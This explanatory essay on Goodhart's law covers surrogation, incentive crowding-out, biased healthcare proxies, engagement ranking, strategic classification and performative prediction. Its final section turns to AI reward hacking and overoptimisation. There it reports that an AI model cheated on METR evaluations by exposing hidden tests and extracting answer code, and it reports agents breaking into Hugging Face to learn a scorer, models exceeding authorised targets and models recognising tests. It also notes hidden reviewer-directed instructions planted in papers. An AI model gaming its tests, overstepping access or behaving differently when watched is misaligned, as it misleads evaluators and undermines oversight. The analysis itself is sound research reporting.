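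These results are better evidence than interviews that a measure can displace its goal even when no reward is involved. But the participants have only just been given the strategy they are supposed to pursue, so they have little attachment to it. Losing sight of somebody else's strategy is a mistake about how to reach a goal, and people can correct it when they notice. Nguyen is concerned with people who stop caring about something they once loved, which would take years to observe.

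Gaming a metric under pressure is also easily mistaken for surrogation. In a 2019 article, Harris and Tayler use surrogation to explain the scandal at the American bank Wells Fargo, whose staff opened accounts that customers had not asked for. They suggest that the bank had let a count of products sold to each customer replace its strategy of building long relationships. That may be true of its senior managers, but a clerk who invents an account to meet a quota is gaming the quota, and knows that she hasn't built a relationship.

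### A fine for late parents

Numbers attached to money can change motives in another way. *A Fine Is a Price* (2000), by the economists Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini, reports a twenty-week study of ten day-care centres in Haifa, Israel. After four weeks, six of the centres began fining parents 10 shekels (about $3 at the time) for collecting a child more than ten minutes late. Over the next few weeks, late collections at these centres rose to about twice their previous level, and they stayed there after the centres abolished the fine in the seventeenth week. There was no such change at the four centres without a fine.

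On the usual interpretation, parents felt guilty about keeping a teacher waiting before the fine, which turned lateness into a service they could buy. Economists call this the crowding-out of motives, in which a payment or penalty weakens people's other reasons for doing something. The guilt did not return after the fine was removed, at least in the three or four weeks that the researchers kept watching.

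Gneezy and Rustichini also offered a simpler explanation. Before the fine, parents did not know what the centre might do if they were always late, and it could have asked the family to leave. They learned from the fine that the worst they had to fear was paying 10 shekels. They still knew this after the fine ended, so the explanation accounts for the lasting rise in lateness without any change in what parents valued. Six centres in one city are also a small basis for a general law about motives.

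Later research suggests that crowding-out depends heavily on circumstances. In another experiment from 2000, Gneezy and Rustichini gave students 50 test questions. Students who received only a flat fee answered about 28 correctly, compared with 23 for those offered an extra tenth of a shekel per correct answer and about 35 for those offered a whole shekel. Psychologists have disagreed for decades over how to interpret their experiments. A 1994 review by Cameron and Pierce found that rewards did little harm to people's interest in a task, whereas a 1999 review by Deci, Koestner and Ryan found that rewards people expected often reduced it. In field studies, gifts and vouchers have mostly increased blood donations, even though blood donation was long the standard example of something payment would spoil.

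Crowding-out seems to be real in some settings, but a number or a price does not always cause it. It also differs from value capture. In Haifa, for example, parents may have stopped feeling guilty, but they did not start wanting to pay fines.

### If people choose to be captured

Many people buy a Fitbit because they hope it will change what they want in the short run. They know they ought to walk more and that a visible score will get them to do so, so capture may give them more control over their lives. Nguyen accepts that capture is often voluntary and says it isn't always wrong. He once tried to base his case on autonomy, but gave up that version after reading feminist critics of the idea that people form their values alone. He now argues that a metric fits badly whether or not someone agreed to it. He compares such consent to accepting a software licence, which the user can take or leave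 but cannot change.

If this reply is right, the force of the objection depends on whether a person gains or loses more by adopting the metric. Someone who already enjoys dancing and long walks may lose a good deal by caring only about steps, but someone who would otherwise stay on the sofa gains even from a badly fitting goal, much as the pupils of an unwilling teacher gained from a narrow bonus. Nguyen observes that people often start by using a Fitbit as a proxy and years later have forgotten what it was a proxy for. That is a reason for the second person to be careful, but hardly a reason to remain inactive.

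People get most of their values from parents, friends and religions, so a critic may ask why getting them from a metric is worse. Nguyen answers with the example of a friend who taught him to love jazz. She gave him a way in, and would have been disappointed if ten years later he had loved exactly what she loved. He thinks values from outside do no harm if people can go on to adapt them. Some families and churches discourage this as firmly as any ranking does, so the difference is one of degree. Still, nobody can reinterpret a rank of 41 the way a believer can reinterpret the duty to honour her parents.

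### Who benefits from vague values

The most serious objection is that unmeasured values have often served the people already in charge. Runciman, as quoted by Boing Boing, says the scores Nguyen distrusts often break the codes of "self-serving professors, bishops and dukes". He thinks university rankings are corrupting because they are useful. A department that says it values a "good fit" can keep hiring its members' friends, and one that measures nothing can hide how little work it does.

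Nguyen describes helping humanities staff at his university agree on goals to put to the administration. They settled on 5% more posts and a 20% increase in the representation of people of colour, because future representatives could keep track of both. He regretted that creativity and diversity of intellectual interests did not make the list. He calls this value swamping, which is related to value capture. In value swamping, people help to set the shared goal themselves, but it still loses its subtler parts because it has to be agreed on a large scale. But a committee could easily have used "creativity" to justify appointing the same sort of people as before, and would have found that harder with the 20% figure.

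Nguyen accepts that large groups need clear targets. He thinks these are justified for vaccination and carbon emissions despite their drawbacks, but sees little benefit in everyone pursuing the same version of fitness, music or family life. He wants people to keep different values for different scales, as a federal country has national and local laws, without letting the largest-scale values displace the others. This approach works well for the cases he names, but it gives less guidance on hiring or university admissions, where a choice is local but other people have a legitimate interest in whether it was fair.

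Nguyen also describes the years before law school rankings rather generously, as a time when applicants read about schools' missions, visited them and thought about what they wanted. Applicants with lawyers in the family could always ask which schools were good. An applicant who knew no lawyers and could not afford to travel had little to go on, and the rankings gave her some of what the others already knew. Nguyen can reply that using a ranking for information is not capture, and his definition supports this. Sauder advises readers of rankings that a difference of one place means nothing, though a difference of ten may. But a single rank is still a poor way to inform her, because it reflects the magazine's priorities. She would learn more from separate figures for each school's fees, exam results and graduates' jobs, and would have to decide for herself which of them mattered.

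## Decisions about people by algorithm: wrong proxies and strategic responses

Law school applicants could ignore the magazine's ranking and look up a school's fees themselves, but patients ranked by a hospital's software usually don't know that the ranking exists. Whoever builds such software must choose an outcome for it to predict, called the target variable (which is different from a target that staff have to reach). A bad choice can do harm even if the predictions are accurate and nobody games them. Other systems work well at first and get worse because people respond to them.

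### Predicting the bill instead of the illness

Many American hospitals and insurers offer extra help to patients with complicated illnesses, and use commercial software to decide who most needs the limited places. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) studied one such product in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*. Health systems applied it to about 70 million Americans a year, according to SCAN Health Plan's slides on the study, *Dissecting algorithmic bias*.

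The software was meant to find people who were going to get sick, but it predicted what each person's care would cost. Cost was a convenient proxy because sick people cost more on average, and every insurer has bills for all its patients but no comparable record of their need. But patients only run up bills when they get care, and Black patients in the United States have less access to it, so their bills can understate their need.

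Suppose care costs $2,000 a year per chronic illness for white patients but $1,500 for Black patients, because Black patients get fewer appointments. A programme admits everyone with predicted costs of at least $12,000. White patients qualify with six illnesses, while Black patients need eight. The predictions could all be correct, so a company that checked them against later bills would find nothing wrong.

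Obermeyer and colleagues checked the scores against health instead. If a score measures need, two patients with the same score should be about equally sick whatever their race. But Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients with the same score, with more signs of uncontrolled illness. Medical records are an imperfect standard too, since people who seldom see a doctor have fewer diagnoses. But that would make Black patients look healthier than they are, so the real gap may have been larger.

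*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* calculates that removing the gap would raise the share of Black patients among those who get extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%. This figure does not come from a trial. Even a perfect prediction of illness would not show which patients would benefit most from extra help.

The researchers also worked with the software's maker on a version that predicted illness as well as cost, which removed most of the gap. In 2024 the US health department adopted a rule requiring hospitals and insurers that receive federal money to look for decision tools that use race, sex, age or similar traits as inputs, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from them. But the software in the study did not use race as an input, so a hospital could follow the rule carefully and still overlook that software.

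An insurer setting next year's budget should predict cost, and this software apparently did that well. Cost became a bad proxy only when somebody used the same prediction to decide who needed a nurse.

### What a reply is worth

Social media companies have a similar problem, because they can observe what users click on but not what they value. In April 2023, Twitter (now X) ranked tweets by estimating the probability that a user would engage with each one in each of ten ways, such as retweeting it, replying or lingering on it for two minutes. Systems of this kind rank posts by a weighted sum of these probabilities.

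Suppose a social media feed ranks posts by expected engagement, counting a like as 1 and a reply as 10. A photograph of a friend's new baby has a 30% chance of a like and a 1% chance of a reply, so it scores 0.4. An insulting post about a politician has a 5% chance of a like and an 8% chance of a reply, so it scores 0.85. The insult ranks first, even if everyone who replies is complaining about it. *Accounting for the social* (2016), a study of Facebook's data systems, treats this kind of scoring as commensuration and argues that such analytics help create the social life they describe.

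Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, tested how well engagement matches what users say they want. In February 2023 they recruited 806 American Twitter users. For each user, they collected the ten tweets that Twitter's ranking would have shown first and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed. The recent tweets served as a baseline, because an angry feed may only mean that the user follows angry people. The users then answered questions about all the tweets, shown in random order.

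Tweets chosen by the ranking expressed more anger than the recent ones, by 0.47 standard deviations (a measure of how much tweets normally vary). They were also more hostile to the reader's political opponents (by 0.24) and left readers thinking slightly worse of those opponents. Overall, users wanted to see the ranking's tweets a little more than the recent ones (by 0.06), but they wanted its political tweets less (by 0.18). Most of these differences are small. Twitter's own experiments had shown that the ranking made people spend more time on the site, so at least for politics, more time spent did not mean that users were getting the tweets they said they wanted.

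A company could instead rank posts by what users say they want to see. Milli and colleagues simulated this by picking the ten tweets each user most wanted to see. The resulting feed was less angry and less partisan, but almost all of the improvement came from removing tweets by the user's opponents and attacks on the user's own side. Attacks on the other side remained about as common as before. People's considered answers are therefore also a proxy, at least if the goal includes a public that can tolerate disagreement. Favoring the less hostile of equally wanted tweets avoided much of this problem. The simulation chose from only about twenty tweets per user, half of which the engagement ranking had already selected.

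Other researchers found that ranking by stated wishes on Facebook reduced how much users saw of their own racial or religious group, whereas on Twitter it had favoured users' own political side. Perhaps people will admit to preferring their own political side but not their own race or religion.

The audit shows what the ranking selects, but not whether the ranking has a lasting effect on people. Milli and colleagues cite large experiments on Facebook and Instagram in which changing the feed's ranking for up to three months had no significant effect on hostility between political camps. Piccardi and colleagues (*Science*, 2025) found a small effect on X when they moved hostile political posts up or down people's feeds for just over a week. The results are compatible, since changing the whole ranking is different from targeting the most hostile posts. But none of these experiments could measure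 what happens when writers notice which posts do well and write more like them.

### Faking ten points

*Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) analyses strategic responses to algorithmic decisions as a game. It starts from a finding that children do better at school if their parents own many books. If a school used this to select pupils, parents would soon buy many books that nobody reads.

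In the game, the decision maker publishes a rule, and applicants then pay to fake their data only if acceptance is worth more to them than the faking costs. The decision maker wants to sort people by what their data would have been without faking.

Suppose every applicant gains 10 from being accepted and loses 1 for each point they fake, and applicants are qualified if their true score is at least 60.

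| True score | With a cut-off of 60 | With a cut-off of 70 |
|---|---|---|
| 45 | Stays out | Stays out |
| 55 | Pays 5 and gets in | Stays out |
| 65 | Gets in free | Pays 5 and gets in |
| 75 | Gets in free | Gets in free |

With a cut-off of 60, everyone above 50 gets in. Someone at exactly 50 would spend 10 to gain 10, so in the model they don't bother. Raising the cut-off to 70 makes the decisions accurate again, except for people at exactly 60, who face the same tie. But qualified people between 60 and 70 now have to fake their scores, or someone who does will take the place they deserve.

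The higher cut-off doesn't reduce the amount of faking either. If each ten-point band has 100 applicants, evenly spread, then about 100 people fake an average of 5 points each under either rule. These people are unqualified when the cut-off is 60 and qualified when it is 70.

The decision maker also has to know what faking costs, which may differ between applicants. If a point costs 2 units for poor applicants and half a unit for rich ones, the poor can add at most five points and the rich at most twenty, and no single cut-off is accurate for both groups. With a cut-off of 70, for example, a qualified poor applicant who starts at 62 stays out, and an unqualified rich one who starts at 52 gets in.

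Hardt and colleagues found a quick way to compute a nearly optimal rule when the costs of gaming it have a simple structure, such as the price of extra books. They proved that the problem is intractable for costs in general. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) shows that no fast method is guaranteed to find even a rule that small changes would not improve, unless a widely held assumption in computer science is false. These results concern worst cases, and ordinary ones may be easier. On data about spam from a Brazilian social network, Hardt and colleagues' method beat a standard one even with only a little simulated gaming, although they had to guess the spammers' costs.

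### Predictions that change the outcome

A prediction can change the data even when nobody fakes anything. A bank that thinks a borrower is risky charges her a higher interest rate, which makes her more likely to default. In *Performative Prediction*, Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) call a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it is meant to predict. Faked scores are a special case, because the decision rule changes the data that applicants submit.

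Suppose 10% of a group of borrowers would default at a bank's basic interest rate. The bank charges more interest for each percentage point of risk it predicts, which adds half a point to the default rate. The bank first predicts that 10% will default, and 15% do. It retrains its model on the new data and predicts 15%, and 17.5% default. After the next retraining, 18.75% default, and the default rate gradually settles at 20%.

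At that point the bank predicts 20% and 20% default, so retraining changes nothing. Perdomo and colleagues call this a performatively stable point. If θ stands for a model's settings, D(θ) for the data people produce when an organisation uses that model, and ℓ for the error on a single case, then a stable model θ* satisfies

θ* = arg min over θ of E[ℓ(Z; θ)], with Z ~ D(θ*)

No other model would have a lower average error on the data that θ* produced, so an auditor who checked θ* for accuracy would pass it. But the bank's records don't show that its own interest rates caused half of the defaults.

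A stable model also isn't necessarily the one with the smallest error. Perdomo and colleagues show this with a biased coin, and the same arithmetic applies to pupils. Suppose the stronger half of a class would pass an exam 70% of the time and the weaker half 30%. Teachers encourage pupils with good predictions and neglect the others, so for every ten points a prediction is above or below 50%, the real chance of passing rises or falls by two points. The stable predictions are 75% and 25%, which match the resulting pass rates. But a program that predicts 83% and 17% has a smaller average squared error, even though the real rates are then 77% and 23%. Its error is smaller because its predictions make the results more lopsided, and lopsided results are easier to predict. This improvement in accuracy lowers the weaker pupils' pass rate from 25% to 23%.

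Organisations usually deal with shifting data by retraining, without asking why the data shifted. Retraining reaches a stable point if a small change in the model has only a small effect on people and the error measure meets certain technical conditions. Otherwise it may never settle. According to *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026), a single stable model may not exist, or may take too much computation to find. *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (2026) notes that a stable mixture of models is always possible, but the organisation then has to choose among them at random. A lender that did this might have trouble explaining to two identical applicants why they faced different rules.

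### Studying, cheating and buying books

Hardt and colleagues treat every change an applicant makes as gaming. In *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?* (2018), Kleinberg and Raghavan treat some changes as improvements that the decision maker wants to encourage. For example, a pupil can raise a test score by learning the subject as well as by cheating.

In their example, a teacher sees only a test score and a homework score. Studying raises both, cheating raises only the test score, and copying answers from the internet raises only the homework score. Suppose an hour of study adds 2 points to each score, while an hour of cheating or copying adds 3 points to the one score it affects. If the grade depends only on the test, the pupil gains more by cheating than by studying. If it depends only on homework, the pupil gains more by copying. If the two scores count equally,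 an hour of study adds 2 points to the grade and an hour of cheating or copying adds only 1.5, so the pupil studies.

This stops working if cheating gets easier. If cheating adds 5 points an hour to one score and copying adds 5 points an hour to the other, half an hour of each raises each score by 2.5 points, more than an hour of study would. No choice of weights will then give a selfish pupil a reason to study. Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that, in general, a decision maker can encourage a given kind of effort unless people can swap it for another kind that does at least as well on what the decision maker sees. They also show that if any sensible rule works, a simple weighted sum does too.

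A rule can also push people into behaviour that is neither cheating nor improvement. Kleinberg and Raghavan cite the political scientist Virginia Eubanks, who studied software that scores families for the risk of child abuse. The software counts a family's use of public services, such as food stamps, so parents who want a low score may avoid help they need.

To tell improvement from gaming, the decision maker has to know what causes what, as John Miller, Smitha Milli and Moritz Hardt argue in *Strategic classification is causal modeling in disguise*. In past data, children with more books do better at school. Perhaps books make children read, or perhaps educated parents both buy books and help with homework. If a school rewarded children for having books, it would get better readers in the first case but only more books in the second. The old records look the same in both cases, because they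 come from a time when nobody bought books to impress a school. An experiment that gave books to some families at random could show whether the books themselves help.

A rule that used only facts people can't change, such as their age, would stop the faking, but it would also leave applicants with no way to earn a better decision. Even a well-designed rule may not encourage the right effort if people misunderstand it. *Incentivizing Desirable Effort Profiles in Strategic Classification* (2025) extends the analysis to applicants who don't know exactly how the rule works or which of their efforts will help them.

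### An experiment with phones in Kenya

Lenders in Kenya offer small loans through phone apps that judge borrowers partly by how they use their phones, which gives borrowers good reason to work out what the apps reward. Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2025), in *Manipulation-Robust Prediction*, built an app with similar incentives and installed it on the phones of 1,557 people in Nairobi. The app recorded more than a thousand features of phone use, such as calls and texts. It did not record loan repayments, because financial rules prevented the researchers from lending.

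The researchers first measured how easily people could change each habit. In some weeks, the app offered a small payment for one kind of behaviour, such as 12 Kenyan shillings (about 12 US cents) for each incoming call. People sent extra texts very readily but were much less able to change how many people they called during working hours.

The researchers then built two kinds of scoring rule to predict facts about people, such as whether they earned a high income. The standard rule used the habits that had best predicted the fact when nobody had a reason to change them. The robust rule also accounted for how much people would change those habits once the app paid for them, so it put less weight on habits that were easy to fake. For income, the standard rule rewarded incoming texts, while the robust rule ignored them and put much less weight on outgoing texts.

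Finally, participants could earn up to 1,000 shillings if the app classified them as, for example, having a high income. The researchers told some of them exactly how the rule worked. Across all such challenges, payments under the standard rule were typically off by $3.78 when the rule was secret. That error rose 23%, to $4.64, when participants knew the rule. The robust rule's error when participants knew it was $4.13, which is 9.3% above that of the secret standard rule.

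This is rare evidence from real people with money at stake, where earlier work had relied on theory and simulation. It is more informative about disclosure than about scoring people by their phone habits. Those habits explained less than 3% of the differences in income, so before anyone adapted, paying everybody the same amount would have been nearly as accurate as either rule. Each challenge also lasted only a week, and people who depend on such loans for years might get better at faking their habits, including those the robust rule relies on.

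Björkegren and colleagues also simulated a lender that keeps a standard rule and retrains it whenever people adapt. In their example, one habit predicts well but is easy to fake. The rule relies on it, people fake it, and the next version drops it in favour of other habits. People then fake those and stop faking the first, so the following version relies on the first habit again. The rule was still switching back and forth after a thousand rounds. Each version had a squared error of 2 or less on the latest data, but over a thousand once people had responded to it. The robust rule's error was about 7 both before and after. The researchers chose the numbers to make the danger visible, so the size of the gap means little, but the simulation shows why a rule that scores well on recent data may still fail once people respond to it.

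### Applicants and authors who write for software

More employers now use AI to read applications, and some applicants adjust what they write because of it. *AI assessment changes human behavior* (Goergen, de Bellis and Klesse, 2025) reports experiments in which people who thought AI would assess them emphasised how analytical they were and played down intuition and feeling. They were not lying, and probably few knew what the software rewarded. But if many applicants do this, an employer who wants intuitive staff will have trouble finding them.

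AI also makes it easier to write what a screener wants to read. Galdin and Silbert's *Making Talk Cheap* (2025) studies cover letters on a website for freelance work. A letter tailored to the job used to be a sign of a good worker, partly because it took effort to write. Once AI tools could produce one in seconds, employers learned much less from it. In the earlier example, if the price of a faked point falls from 1 to 0.1, an applicant can add almost 100 points and still come out ahead. No cut-off can then separate qualified people from the rest, and the employer needs another kind of evidence, such as a supervised test.

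In July 2025 the Japanese newspaper *Nikkei* reported that more than a dozen research papers contained hidden instructions for AI reviewers to give a favourable verdict. One author defended the text as a trap for reviewers who broke the rules by letting AI do their work. Recruitment firms have also reported hidden text in CVs. Nobody knows how common either practice is, because counts include only the attempts that somebody noticed. The presence of a hidden instruction also doesn't prove that the software followed it.

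### Explaining a rule without giving it away

Organisations often cite gaming as a reason to keep their rules secret. In the Kenyan experiment, secrecy worked for a while. Participants' average behaviour moved in the direction the rule rewarded in only 38.5% of the comparisons when they did not know the rule, against 75.4% when they did. Openness reduced accuracy even with the better method, since the standard rule, kept secret, was more accurate than the robust rule that participants could see.

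But secrecy tends not to last. Björkegren and colleagues cite a news report about a fraudster who spent months studying a digital lender's decisions with 30 SIM cards, worked out its secret rule and took $30,000 in a day. Hardt and colleagues note that outsiders can often learn a rule from the decisions it produces, and Kleinberg and Raghavan add that secrecy favours insiders who already know how the system works. An honest applicant with one phone has neither advantage, so secrecy hides a rule more effectively from honest applicants than from people likely to abuse it.

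How much an organisation risks by publishing a decision rule depends on what the rule rewards. A lender that rewards paying bills on time should want borrowers to know, provided that paying on time really does make them safer borrowers. If it rewards receiving more text messages, the rule will stop working once published, but it was never a good reason to refuse anyone a loan. The difficult cases are in between, where a signal is informative but easy to fake and nobody has found a better one. Fraud detection is the clearest example, because a published list of warning signs would mostly help fraudsters.

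European data protection law gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic" of automated decisions. In *Beyond Explanation*, Stewart (2026) argues that this information is not enough to challenge a decision. An applicant who learns that her risk score was 0.73 cannot check whether it is correct. Stewart would let her submit altered versions of her own application, up to 50 times, and see how the score changes, without seeing the model. In one example, a 58-year-old woman scores 0.42 on a hiring test with a pass mark of 0.60. When she changes her graduation year from 1991 to 2011, her score rises to 0.71, and the employer has to explain why.

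In support, Stewart collected 168 legal disputes over automated decisions. Among those resolved, challengers who had some access to evidence about the system succeeded in 101 of 109 cases, and those who had none succeeded in one of 11. As Stewart accepts, this is weak evidence that access helps challengers succeed. Lawyers avoid cases they can't prove, strong cases are more likely to get access, and Stewart classified all the cases alone. The argument for a right to test a decision rests mainly on fairness, since people can hardly contest a score if they have no way to show it is wrong.

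Stewart thinks a limit of 50 attempts would prevent applicants from working out the whole rule. That is plausible for one person, but a company that pooled the attempts of a thousand rejected applicants would have 50,000. A regulator could reduce the risk by letting applicants change only details that should make no difference, such as a name or date format. Nobody gains much by learning that a good rule ignores these details, and the owner of a rule that doesn't ignore them has little claim to keep it secret.

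Such a test would not have helped a Black patient whom the health software ranked too low. Changing the race on her file would not have changed her score, because the software did not use race. Obermeyer and colleagues found the problem by comparing the scores and illnesses of many patients. No single patient could have done this, even if the company had fully explained her own score.

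## AI systems that exploit their own scores

People in Nairobi sent extra text messages because an app paid them to score well. Many AI systems also adapt to a score, because developers train them that way. The system tries something, a program scores the result, and the training software adjusts the system so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more likely. After many thousands of rounds, the system is good at whatever raises the score. If the score leaves out part of what the developers wanted, the system may exploit the omission.

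### What the score stands for

A company that wants a helpful chatbot cannot ask a person about every answer the chatbot gives in training. Instead it pays people to compare some pairs of answers, and trains a second program, called a reward model, to predict their choices. The reward model gives each answer a number r. Developers usually assume that a person prefers answer A to answer B with probability

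1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

so the chance is 50% if the two numbers are equal and 88% if A is ahead by 2. The chatbot then trains on these numbers. They are a proxy for people's choices, which are themselves a proxy for helpfulness. If people tend to pick longer answers, the reward model will favour length, and the chatbot will get wordier whether or not this helps anyone.

Developers can use automatic tests to score programming tasks. Suppose a system has to write a program that sorts lists, and the test tries three lists. A program that only stores the three correct answers will pass, as will one that can sort, and training rewards both equally.

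Developers also use AI models as judges. In *Inducing Reward-Free Judging Rubrics that Reduce Over-Crediting in Agent Evaluation*, Quinn, Dylan and colleagues (2026) studied a judge that reads the record of an AI agent's work on a customer service task. The agent may write a polite confirmation even though the booking failed. With generic instructions, the judge passed 17.3% of failed attempts. Instructions based on known outcomes cut this to 11.5%, but the difference was only three attempts, and the study used one small model.

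Reward hacking occurs when an AI system scores well on its training or test objective without doing what its designers meant to reward. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) gives examples including a boat in a racing game that circled to collect power-ups instead of following the track, and a robot that got credit for grasping an object by placing itself between the object and the camera. Neither system needs to have intended a trick, because training made the behaviour more common when it scored well.

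### When a proxy cannot be hacked

Skalse and colleagues asked when raising a proxy could never make things worse. They compare policies, which are rules for choosing actions. A proxy is hackable if, for some pair of policies π and π′,

J_proxy(π′) > J_proxy(π) but J_true(π′) < J_true(π)

where J is the total reward a policy earns on average. Switching from π to π′ then raises the score but gives a worse result.

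In one example, a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to the owner. A proxy that gives a point only for the attic is hackable, because it ranks a clean attic above a clean bedroom and kitchen, which together are worth 2. But if the proxy gives a point each for the attic and the bedroom but not the kitchen, no set of clean rooms scores higher than a set that is worth more to the owner.

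That proxy stops being safe once the robot can choose rooms at random. Suppose that under plan X the robot cleans only the attic, on six days out of ten, and under plan Y it cleans the kitchen every day and the attic on five days out of ten. The proxy gives X 0.6 points a day and Y 0.5, but X is worth 0.6 to the owner and Y is worth 1.5. Skalse and colleagues prove more generally that if a system can choose among all randomised policies, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks every policy exactly as the true goal does or gives every policy the same score.

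With a finite list of policies, an unhackable proxy that does neither always exists, except in a rare special case that *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) later identified. But designers who cannot write down the true goal cannot check whether their own proxy is unhackable.

A hackable proxy may never lead to hacking, because the definition by Skalse and colleagues counts any pair of policies that the proxy ranks wrongly, even if training would never produce them. A robot that solved climate change instead of washing the dishes would score badly and do a great deal of good, but they note that it is very unlikely to discover how. They concede that their definition may be too strict, and wrote in 2022 that developers who took some care had usually avoided reward hacking.

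### The gold-model experiment

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how much optimisation a typical proxy can withstand, a question the theorems leave open. Having people rate enough answers would have been too expensive, so they used a large "gold" reward model instead and treated its preferences as the truth. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, most of which the researchers used to train much smaller proxy models. They then optimised a language model against a proxy and tracked its scores from both the proxy and the gold model.

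One way to optimise is best-of-n, in which the language model writes n answers and a program keeps the one with the highest proxy score. The other is reinforcement learning, which changes the language model itself. With both methods, the proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose at first and then fell.

They measured optimisation by d, the square root of the KL divergence, a standard measure of how far the optimised answers have moved from the original model's. For best-of-n the divergence is ln n − (n − 1)/n. The gold score R, counted from the starting point, followed these curves:

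Best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

Reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β ln d)

Here α reflects how fast the gold score rises at first, and β how strongly further optimisation drags it down. With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.25, best-of-n gives:

| Answers per question | d | Gold score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.18 | 0.83 |
| 148 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 0.66 |

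Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data for up to 1,000 answers, then found that it also held for up to 60,000. This is better evidence for the formula than if they had fitted it to all the data afterwards. Larger proxy models and more comparisons gave better gold scores. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the proxies were hardly better than chance.

The fall is surprising because in the hiring example with normal errors, the top scorer's true value never fell. Gao and colleagues therefore conclude that either the errors had a different distribution or another of the Goodhart mechanisms caused the fall.

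Whether the decline counts as reward hacking depends on the definition. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) restricts the term to cases where the optimised system does worse on the true goal than the system the developers started with. In the example above, the gold score would return to its starting value of zero only at about 24 million answers per question. Going from 148 answers to 60,000 would not be reward hacking by this definition, though it would waste computing power and make the answers worse.

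The experiment's main weakness is that it uses the gold model in place of human judges. The model's score could fall while people still liked the answers, or people could start to dislike the answers before the score fell.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports the same rise and fall for methods that train a language model directly on comparisons, without a separate reward model. The reinforcement learning formula and a simple quadratic in d both fitted well, so the shape of the curve seems better established than its exact equation.

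Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, asked how much optimisation a given amount of data can support. In their model, the best possible gain grows roughly in proportion to

√min(ln M, K)

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the permitted KL divergence. Once K is well above ln M, more optimisation can't raise the limit and may do harm. More data raises it very slowly. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000, as they did in their experiments, increases √ln M only from 2.5 to 3.6. This formula explained 99.2% of the variation in peak gold scores across ten small proxies, but ln M without the square root explained 99.0%, so the experiments barely distinguish the two. They also used a gold model, and have yet to test the law on human preferences.

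### One model, three time horizons

A model can exploit the tests that outsiders use to measure it, as well as the ones its developers use to train it. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, calculates a widely quoted measure called the time horizon. METR first finds out how long skilled professionals need for each of a set of tasks, mostly in software. An AI model then attempts each task six times, and METR fits a curve that predicts the model's chance of success from the time a professional needs. The 50% time horizon is the task length, in human time, at which that chance is one half. If a model completes 90% of one-hour tasks, half of eight-hour tasks and 10% of 64-hour tasks, its horizon is eight hours, although it may finish an eight-hour task much faster than a person would.

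In June 2026, METR (2026) reported that GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, cheated more often than any public model it had tested in the same set-up. METR defines cheating as exploiting faults in the test environment or using methods that the task forbids. In one task, Sol's intermediate submissions contained code that revealed hidden tests. In another, Sol extracted hidden source code containing the expected answer. METR adds that the wording of the instructions can also affect how often models cheat.

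The estimated horizon depends almost entirely on what METR does with those attempts:

| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (the usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR does not regard any of these as a robust measurement. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* points out that the lowest would put Sol roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6, an earlier model from OpenAI's rival Anthropic.

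The spread is so wide partly because the test has few long tasks. According to The Decoder, only five of the 228 tasks last 16 hours or more, which makes 30 attempts. If 8 of those were honest successes, 15 were cheats and 7 were failures, the success rate would be 27% when METR counts cheats as failures, 77% when it counts them as successes, and 53% when it leaves them out. The horizon would therefore be shorter than these tasks in the first case and longer in the other two.

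None of the three rules is obviously right. An attempt that ended in cheating doesn't show whether the model could have done the task honestly. Counting it as a failure may underrate the model, while counting it as a success treats finding a loophole as doing the job. METR relied instead on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI had supplied, and judged that Sol was not far ahead of other leading models. OpenAI also had to approve the report, though METR says this did not alter its conclusions. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, a METR update from November (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), describes the capabilities that matter for AI research as getting harder to measure.

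METR was reassured that Sol misbehaved so openly, because OpenAI would probably have noticed anything worse. METR would worry more about a later model with few visible faults, because it might have learned to evade detection. In July, OpenAI agents in a security test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR concluded in August that the break-in seemed aimed mainly at learning how the test's scorer worked.

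OpenAI then built a test of whether a model goes beyond its authorised target when a task is difficult or impossible. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that Sol did so 48% of the time without its production safeguards, and Astra 0% of the time. That is a big improvement if Astra behaves the same way outside the test. But OpenAI designed the test and wanted a low figure, so the figure is now a target as well as a measure. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes OpenAI as saying that a later version of Astra showed more signs of "evaluation awareness", or recognising that it is being tested. The more often a model recognises a test, the less its behaviour in tests reveals about its behaviour elsewhere.

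### Benchmarks as targets for developers

Developers can also raise a published score themselves. Companies announce new models with tables of results on benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks, and customers and investors read these tables. A score can mislead because the developer gamed it, the answers got into the training data, or the tests are faulty.

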